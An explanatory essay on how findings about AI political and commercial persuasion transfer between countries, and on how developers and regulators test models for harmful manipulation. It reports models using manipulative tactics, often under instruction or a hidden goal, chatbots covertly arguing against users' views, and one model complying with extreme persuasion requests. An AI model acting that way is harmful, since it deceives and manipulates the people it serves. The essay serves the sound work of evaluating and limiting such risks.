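*Elements of External Validity* (Egami and Hartman, 2023) distinguishes four ways a study can differ from the situation someone wants to know about: the people, the treatment, the outcome and the setting. In AI persuasion, the treatment includes the model, its instructions, its language and the topic. The outcome includes both what researchers measure and when they measure it. The setting covers everything around the conversation, such as an election campaign or a payment for finishing the chat.

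The treatment and the outcome can change an effect a good deal even when the people stay the same. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation moved British opinion further than a single message did. The timing of the measurement can matter even more. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants from their expert-persuader experiments 5 to 10 months later, only about 14% of the AI's effect on attitudes remained. A team that measured opinion immediately in one country and ten months later in another could therefore find a sevenfold difference between two identical populations.

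The appendix to *Elements of External Validity* treats an effect's sign separately from its size. To generalise the sign, researchers can deliberately vary the people, topics and settings, and check whether the effect has the same sign each time. Estimating the size in a new country requires more information.

### The reweighting formula

Pearl and Bareinboim's simplest example is a trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply to New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond in the same way in both cities, the New York effect is an average of the Los Angeles effects for each age group, weighted by how many New Yorkers belong to each:

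effect in the target country = Σ (effect for type z × share of type z in the target country)

In Pearl and Bareinboim's notation, the formula is P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z), where do(x) means that researchers assign treatment x, an asterisk marks the target population, and Σ means adding up over all types of people, z. The effects for each type, P(y | do(x), z), come from an experiment in the tested country. The share of each type, P\*(z), can come from an ordinary survey in the target country.

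Suppose an experiment in country A finds that an AI moves people with low trust in AI by 4 points and people with high trust by 12 (invented figures).

| | Low trust | High trust | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in country A | 70% | 30% | 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 12 = 6.4 points |
| Share in country B | 30% | 70% | 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 12 = 9.6 points |

The AI is 50% more persuasive in country B than in country A, even though people with the same level of trust respond identically in both countries. A team that reused country A's 6.4 points for country B would underestimate the effect there by a third.

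Reweighting also makes an estimate less precise. Suppose 1,000 people took part in country A. Only about 300 of them had high trust, but the estimate for country B depends mostly on those 300, so it is about as precise as a simple average from 570 people. If only 5% of the sample had high trust, the estimate would be about as precise as a simple average from 100 people. An experiment large enough to estimate the effect in the country where it took place may therefore be far too small to estimate it in a very different country.

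### When trust isn't the real cause

The formula assumes that people of the same type respond in the same way in both countries. Pearl and Bareinboim show how this assumption can fail when researchers use a stand-in for the trait that matters. In their example, age affects how people respond, but the researchers have measured only language skills, which are related to age. If the two cities have the same mix of ages but New Yorkers acquire those skills earlier, the effect measured in Los Angeles applies to New York without adjustment, and reweighting by language skills would introduce an error.

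A survey question about trust in AI could mislead in the same way. Suppose 30% of people really have high trust in both countries, so the true effect is 6.4 points in each. But in country B, many people give high ratings out of politeness, and 70% report high trust. The formula then gives 9.6 points for country B, which is 3.2 points too high. Out of every 100 people in country B, 70 report high trust, but the AI moves 30 of them by 12 points and the other 40 by only 4. Their average effect is therefore about 7.4 points, compared with 12 for people who report high trust in country A.

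We can't tell from the survey which of these situations holds, because 70% report high trust in either case. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that researchers need to know why two populations differ, not only by how much. Before putting the gap in reported trust between Indians and Americans into the formula, researchers should therefore check, for example with anchoring vignettes, how much of it comes from differences in how people answer.

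Even if the trust ratings are accurate, trust may not cause the larger effect, because random assignment determines who talks to the AI but not who trusts it. People with high trust may also be younger or less interested in politics. *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity*, by EGAP, a network of researchers who study governance and politics, warns that an unmeasured trait of this kind may cause the difference in effects. EGAP recommends also randomly assigning the factor suspected of changing the effect.

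Researchers have tested whether warning people about AI persuasion reduces its effect. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), which used conversations of at least three exchanges, the AI's effect was 48% smaller among participants who first received a general warning than among those who received none. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) also found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent reduces persuasion. But in *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conspiracy beliefs, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect.

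If a warning lowers an effect from 10 points to 5.2, the formula gives 9.0 points for a country where 20% of people are on their guard and 6.2 for one where 80% are. This estimate is better founded than the one based on trust, because the warning caused the difference. But it makes the doubtful assumption that having once read a news story about AI persuasion has the same effect as a warning immediately before a chat. The result on conspiracy beliefs also suggests that the 48% reduction may not apply to other topics.

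A third problem arises if the treatment changes the trait, as it may have in the DeepMind study, which measured trust only after the conversation. Pearl and Bareinboim show that the correct weights are then the shares of Indians who would have high or low trust after talking to the AI. Finding those shares requires an experiment in India or a strong assumption, for example that Indians who already choose to use chatbots are like those who don't. The AI literacy experiments avoided the problem by asking about trust before and after the conversation.

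### What fails between the United States and India

The formula gives the right answer if researchers have measured every effect modifier that differs between the two countries, the tested sample includes every type of person in the target country, and the treatment, outcome and setting are the same. Pearl and Bareinboim check such conditions with a "selection diagram", which has arrows from causes to effects and a marker wherever the two populations might differ in how a variable's value is determined. Variables without a marker work the same way in both populations. If every variable had a marker, no finding from the tested country could be applied to the target country.

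A diagram for the United States and India would need many markers. The DeepMind team recorded participants' initial views before the conversation. Initial view is a likely modifier of the effect, so a researcher could reweight the American results to match Indian starting positions. But those positions concern different policies, and an American who rates an American policy at 60 isn't necessarily the same type of person as an Indian who rates a reform of farm subsidies at 60.

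The samples also leave out many Indians. An online American sample contains hardly anyone like the rural voters in Uttar Pradesh on whom media-literacy tips had almost no effect, and the formula has no figure for untested people like them. A researcher can only give a range. Suppose such people make up 40% of a country, the AI moves everyone else by 8 points on average, and its effect on the untested group is between 0 and 15 points. The national effect is then between 4.8 points (0.6 × 8) and 10.8 points (0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 15). More American participants would not narrow this range much, but even a small experiment in rural India could.

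Some outcomes in the DeepMind study also involved different amounts of money in each country. Participants who considered a donation could give up a bonus of $3 in the United States, £3 in Britain or ₹180 in India. At recent exchange rates, ₹180 is roughly $2, so a donation cost Indians less than Americans. In the investment task, people could stake an extra bonus of $1, £1 or ₹180, so Indians risked about twice as much money as Americans. ₹180 also buys more in India than $2 does in the United States, which further complicates the comparison. The different amounts could partly explain any difference in how often people donated or invested.

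Researchers can test the formula on a country they have already studied. With the DeepMind data, they could predict the Indian results by reweighting the American and British ones, then compare the prediction with the actual results. But the data include only about 300 Indians per condition in each subject area, so rough agreement would be weak evidence for the formula.

The election experiments may offer a better test, because the Americans' more extreme starting preferences may explain part of the gap with Canada. One could use Lin and colleagues' data to estimate how large the American effect would have been if initial ratings had been distributed as they were in Canada. If the estimate for policy conversations rose from 3.8 points to nearly 10, starting preferences would account for most of the gap. If it stayed near 3.8, something else would have to explain the gap. The test would work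 only if enough Americans had moderate preferences to represent the many Canadians who did.

### From a paid experiment to everyday use

All of these calculations estimate what an experiment would find in another country, not what happens when people use a chatbot at home for their own purposes. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested how much this difference matters in a preregistered field experiment with 3,160 participants.

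One group used a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy, only when the topic came up naturally. Another group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. These effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a policy question with two possible answers.

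In the election experiments, roughly one in ten Canadians and Poles changed how they said they would vote, compared with about one in 25 Americans, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). That is a gap of about six percentage points and a ratio of 2.5. The difference in Kalla's experiment was larger, with a gap of 20 points and a ratio of more than ten even when measured in standard deviations. The questions were different, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the difference between an experiment and everyday use can matter more than the difference between countries.

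But the two forms of persuasion differed in more than their setting. One was open, while the other was covert and could begin only once the topic came up. The average of 0.034 could result if about one person in eleven had a conversation as persuasive as the open one and the rest never discussed the policy. It could also result if most people discussed the policy but the covert arguments were weak. If the topic rarely came up, the effect could be several times larger in a country where people often discuss economic policy with chatbots, but if the arguments were weak, more frequent discussion would add little.

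Everyday use is unlikely to reduce the effects found in experiments by the same proportion in every country. If a persuasive conversation moves people by 10 points in two countries, but 5% of people have one in the first and 20% in the second, the average effects across the two populations are 0.5 and 2 points. An experiment that gave every participant a conversation would find no difference between the countries. If everyday use did reduce every country's effect to about a tenth of the experimental result, the 10.0 points in the Canadian election experiment and the 3.8 points in American policy conversations would become roughly 0.9 and 0.4, and the difference between the countries would hardly matter in most elections.

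To predict everyday effects, researchers also need to know how often people in each country discuss politics, money or health with a chatbot. Communication researcher Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. Even if an AI were equally persuasive in two countries, the cost per persuaded voter could differ considerably.

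In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) claims that persuasion in studies does not carry over to the real world. The field experiment supports this for covert arguments on one policy, but not for open persuasion, which had a large effect on people who had used an ordinary chatbot for weeks. Kalla argues that chatbots cannot force anyone into such a conversation, so survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies. That is a fair objection to applying their results to all users, but someone who asks a chatbot how to vote has chosen to have that conversation. If such requests are common in a country, the results for open persuasion may be the better guide.

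### Simulated participants

A cheaper way to estimate effects in untested countries would be to have language models play the participants. Researchers could tell one model to act as a 45-year-old shopkeeper in Lucknow who opposes a policy, have a second model try to persuade it, and ask the first for its opinion before and after. They could repeat this thousands of times for any country in a day. The method would also give estimates for types of people whom no online panel reaches, but there would be little evidence that those estimates were right.

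The DeepMind study gives a reason to be cautious about simulated participants. Akbulut and colleagues generated simulated dialogues to collect more of the model's replies about public policy. In conversations with real people, 30.3% of the replies contained a manipulative tactic when the model had instructions to use such tactics, and 8.8% did when it had only a hidden goal. Both rates were higher in the simulated dialogues. Akbulut and colleagues think this is probably because simulated participants behave differently from real ones.

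Propensity should be easier to measure with simulation than efficacy, because the persuading model is real and only its partner is artificial. Yet the partner's behaviour apparently changed how often the model tried to manipulate. Efficacy depends completely on the artificial partner, since it is measured by how much that partner's opinion changes. Akbulut and colleagues argue that any safety test with simulated users is only as good as the simulation, because manipulation succeeds only if a human actually changes their view.

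A model can also imitate a country's opinions well and still get the effect of persuasion wrong. In the invented petition example, where 20% and 40% of the control groups sign, a model that imitated ordinary behaviour in both countries well would reproduce the 20-point difference between them. It could still predict that the AI adds 20 points in one country and 2 in the other, when it really adds 10 in both. Researchers simulating Indians would therefore need to compare the simulated treatment effects with those from an experiment on real Indians, not just compare the simulated opinions with an Indian survey. Ideally, they would also check whether the simulation predicts how the effects differ between countries.

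The comparison should use results that were not in the model's training data. A model trained on reports of the election experiments might correctly predict a larger effect in Poland than in the United States just by reproducing the published result. Unpublished experiments, or new ones with predictions registered in advance, would avoid this problem.

Simulations are probably less accurate for some populations than for others. Models learn to imitate people from text, and people who rarely go online or read poorly have written little of it. A model simulating a villager from Uttar Pradesh may therefore draw mostly on what other people have written about villagers. It will also read every message easily and reply in fluent sentences, which many real villagers could not do. Simulation is thus likely to be least reliable where researchers lack real participants, and a close match with educated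 internet users in Delhi would be weak evidence of its accuracy in the countryside.

Simulations are still useful for preparing an experiment. A team could use them to find instructions that make a model invent deadlines in Hindi, have Hindi speakers check the replies, and then test the worst cases on people. The search only has to find examples of bad behaviour, so it can succeed even if the simulated participants respond unrealistically. Estimating how much those replies would change opinions in India requires Indian participants.

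## How developers and regulators use results from a few countries

Google DeepMind runs tests with human participants to see whether its Gemini models are dangerously persuasive. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes one such test, on 610 people in Britain, and reports the company's conclusion that the model was acceptable to release. The test therefore used British participants as a proxy for users around the world.

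### Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", which are abilities that could lead to severe harm if the company took no precautions. Google DeepMind (2025) added one for harmful manipulation in September 2025. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and if severe harm could reasonably follow. *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps this definition and still calls the level exploratory. The definition doesn't mention countries or give a numerical threshold for "substantially".

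An "alert threshold" below the critical level is meant to warn the company before a model becomes dangerous. If a model reaches this threshold, the company investigates further. It may then add safeguards, or move the threshold if it judges the model to be far from the critical level. If a model doesn't reach the critical level, the company considers the risk acceptable.

To test Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind had 421 people recruited through Prolific chat with an AI instructed to push a position and given a list of manipulative tactics it could use. Another 189 read one-sided cards instead. The AI had a larger effect than the cards on most measures of belief and behaviour. However, the company found no significant difference between Gemini 3 Pro and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the results were not close to the alert threshold. Gemini 3 Pro did use manipulative tactics more often than its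 predecessor, but the company based its decision mainly on how effective the manipulation was, because the critical level concerns what a person misusing the model could achieve.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* refers to the same assessment, so the British sample supported the release of a second model. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a new evaluation, in which the largest odds ratio for belief change was 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. The *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card (2026) also cites studies on people and places the model below the alert threshold, but notes that tests may not reveal a model's full abilities. Neither the 3.1 Pro card nor the 3.7 Flash card gives the number of participants or their country.

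Google DeepMind relied on the previous results for the next version because, according to *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), the model had no meaningful new capabilities in the areas the framework covers. Yet its score on an automated safety test across several languages was 5.4 percentage points worse than its predecessor's, while its general text safety score improved by 0.4 points. The multilingual test checks compliance with content policies, not manipulation. Still, a model can become less safe in some languages without becoming more capable, so an old result may be a poor guide to how often the new version will manipulate people in those languages.

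An odds ratio of 3.6 is also hard to apply to other countries, because the size of the increase depends on how common the outcome already is. The same ratio would raise an outcome from 5% to 16% in one country and from 40% to 71% in another. The estimate is also imprecise. If 20% of the card readers in the Gemini 3 Pro test showed the outcome, the 95% interval would be about 2.4 to 5.4, and wider if the measure covered only some participants.

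In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's post about its three-country study, King (2026) wrote that changes in how people think and act vary heavily by topic, culture and context. King plans to study audio, video, images and AI agents next, but does not mention adding more countries.

That study does include people outside the West, but Akbulut and colleagues pooled the three countries when they calculated the AI's effects. A pooled figure can hide a problem in one country. Suppose the alert threshold were 15 percentage points and the true effects were 10 points in both the United States and Britain and 25 in India. Indians made up 27% of the sample, so the pooled effect would be about 14 points and the model would pass, even though its effect in India was 10 points above the threshold.

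### Other developers and the British government

In 2024, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in American states to evaluate how persuasive GPT-4o's voice mode was. In April 2025, it removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework and said it would handle the problem in other ways, such as restricting political campaigning. Anthropic tested its models' written arguments in 2024 on English speakers, using mostly American topics, and said it had no evidence that the results would hold in other cultures. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes harmful manipulation in its assessment of dangerous capabilities.

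Testing whether a model will agree to manipulate people doesn't require human participants. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked models to persuade people of harmful ideas, for example about radicalisation. GPT and Claude models almost never complied with requests on extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. A reliable refusal protects people however persuadable they are, so these tests are worth running. But refusals may not hold in every language, and many forms of political persuasion are legitimate enough that a model shouldn't refuse them.

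The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests persuasion on people. Its researchers helped run the expert-persuader experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader. These experiments provide some of the best evidence on recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, but all the policies were British.

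### What European rules require

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, or that exploit vulnerabilities such as age, disability or poverty. As Akbulut and colleagues note, the ban applies only where the practice causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Researchers can't ethically cause such harm in an experiment, so they measure small stand-ins for it, such as participants giving up part of a bonus. Akbulut and colleagues argue that small harms to individuals are still worth detecting because they can add up across a society.

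An average effect is weak evidence of whether a system is legal. A chatbot that persuades most people no better than a leaflet could still break the law if it pushes isolated pensioners into ruinous investments. Testing in more countries would not reveal this harm unless the participants included such people.

Developers can voluntarily use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they meet the Act's separate duties for general-purpose models. Under its safety chapter, signatories must assess four risks in the most capable models, including harmful manipulation. Evaluations should have high external validity, meaning that results should hold outside the test, but the chapter has no specific rule that participants must come from the countries where people use the model.

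None of the three countries in the DeepMind study is in the EU. A developer could argue that a British sample is close enough to European users, which may be true but shouldn't be assumed. The best evidence from EU voters is the Polish election experiment, where the effect was more than twice as large as in American policy conversations. A European regulator could reasonably ask for at least some EU participants, preferably from several countries.

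### Should developers test in every region?

Regional testing is most useful when a result is close to a threshold. Canadian policy conversations had about 2.6 times the effect of American ones, so a model that reaches half the threshold in one country might exceed it in another. If the model reaches only a tenth of the threshold, a difference of that size wouldn't change the decision. Google DeepMind says it allows a safety margin for the limits of its evaluations, which could cover untested countries if it were large enough.

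Testing in other countries could also show that a model is less dangerous than expected. In the expert-persuader experiments, the AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to messages of human length and speed, about 51 words every 92 seconds, its four-point lead over coached debaters disappeared. People who read slowly may get less from long replies, so a test on fluent readers could overstate the effect on slower ones.

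Paying participants is not a serious obstacle. A study the size of the Gemini 3 Pro test in each of 20 countries would need 12,200 people. At £12 an hour for half an hour, plus a £3 bonus, paying them would cost about £110,000. Platform fees, translation and local staff would add to this, but the total would still be small compared with the cost of developing a leading model.

A better objection to testing every release in many countries is that it would take too long. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash to 21 July, 13 August and 2 September 2026. Three versions in six weeks leave little time to translate materials, obtain ethical approval and recruit participants in 20 countries. A developer could instead test each release in one or two countries to check whether it is more persuasive than the previous model. It could run the study in all 20 countries once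 a year, and after any large jump in persuasiveness, to measure how the effects vary between countries.

Testing in more countries also raises a serious ethical objection, because it means trying to manipulate more people. In the DeepMind study, participants believed that invented charities and products were real until the researchers explained the deception in a video and text and tested whether participants had understood. Explaining the deception is harder with people who read poorly or rarely use computers. An internal Google DeepMind ethics committee, chaired by outside academics, supervised the study. A local committee would be better able to judge which political or medical topics are too sensitive in its country. King says the company is still working out how to ethically test higher-stakes topics, such as deeply held personal beliefs.

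Small samples can also make a country look unusual by chance. With 421 people in the AI group and 189 in the control group, the estimated effect on a yes-or-no outcome has a standard error of about 4.4 points if roughly half of each group say yes. If the true effect were 10 points in all 20 countries, the highest estimate would still average about 18 points. A developer that acted on the highest estimate would often raise a false alarm, then find nothing unusual when it repeated the test.

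Researchers can reduce this problem by moving each country's estimate towards the average, a method called partial pooling:

adjusted estimate = average + w × (country estimate − average)

w = variance of true effects ÷ (variance of true effects + sampling variance)

If true effects vary between countries about as much as the estimates vary by chance, w, the weight on a country's own estimate, is one half. With an average of 10 points, an estimate of 18 then becomes 14. If countries hardly differ, w is close to zero and every estimate moves almost to the average. The method uses evidence from all the countries without assuming that they are identical. It can still move the estimate for an unusual country too close to the average, so researchers should also publish the unadjusted estimates.

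These objections are reasons to limit the number of countries tested, but none justifies testing only in Britain. Testers can choose countries where many people use the model, or whose populations differ in ways likely to matter, such as language, literacy and experience with AI.

### Designing a test in several countries

Researchers should give everyone some common topics and some local ones. The DeepMind study's financial and health tasks work as common topics because the funds and supplements were fictitious, so researchers could describe the same products everywhere. Local policies make the test more realistic, but three per country, as in the DeepMind study, are too few. If effects vary between policies with a standard deviation of two points, using three policies per country gives a comparison of two countries a margin of error of at least about 3.2 points, however many people take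 part. Using ten would lower that minimum to about 1.8 points. A gap between countries that appears on both common and local topics is unlikely to be due to the choice of topics.

Bonuses should have similar value to participants in each country. The DeepMind study's ₹180 bonus was worth less than the American $3 at market exchange rates, but it had the purchasing power of roughly $9, because about ₹20 buys in India what $1 buys in the United States. A bonus of about ₹60 would have matched the American one in purchasing power. Even bonuses with equal purchasing power may not matter equally to people with different incomes, so researchers could randomly offer two amounts in each country and measure how much the amount affects donations.

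Each country needs its own randomly assigned control group. If that group reads cards arguing one side of an issue, researchers can test whether the AI persuades better than ordinary written material. But a poor translation could weaken the cards in one country and make the AI look more persuasive there. Adding a second control group that chats with the AI about a neutral subject would let researchers detect this problem by measuring the effect of the cards.

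People should be able to chat in the language they normally use, and by voice if they read poorly. Native speakers should check the instructions and a sample of the replies. Researchers who use a model to count manipulative tactics need to check it in each language. Akbulut and colleagues used 5,401 human annotations of 499 chatbot replies to assess their model. They measured propensity only in public policy conversations because they had validated the model only there.

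The number of participants needed depends on the size of the difference that matters. The table shows roughly how many people a study needs in each country for an 80% chance of detecting a difference in effects between two countries.

| Difference between the two effects | Yes-or-no outcome | Rating from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 1,600 | 250 |
| 5 points | 6,300 | 1,000 |

These figures are for AI and control groups of equal size, a yes-or-no outcome near 50%, and final ratings with a standard deviation of 20 points after adjustment for initial ratings. Studies that use ratings need far fewer people, but ratings can't replace measures of behaviour such as signing petitions and donating.

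For each country, researchers should publish the results for the AI and control groups, the effect in percentage points, and its 95% interval. They should also decide in advance how large an effect would delay a release. A sensible rule is to compare this threshold with the upper end of each country's interval, not with the estimate. For example, if the threshold were 15 points, a model with an estimated effect of 10 points among 610 people would not pass, because the interval would extend to almost 19. With the same estimate from 3,000 people in two equal groups, the model would pass, because the upper end would be about 13.6. This rule gives developers a reason to recruit enough people in every country, since a small sample makes it harder to show that a model is safe.
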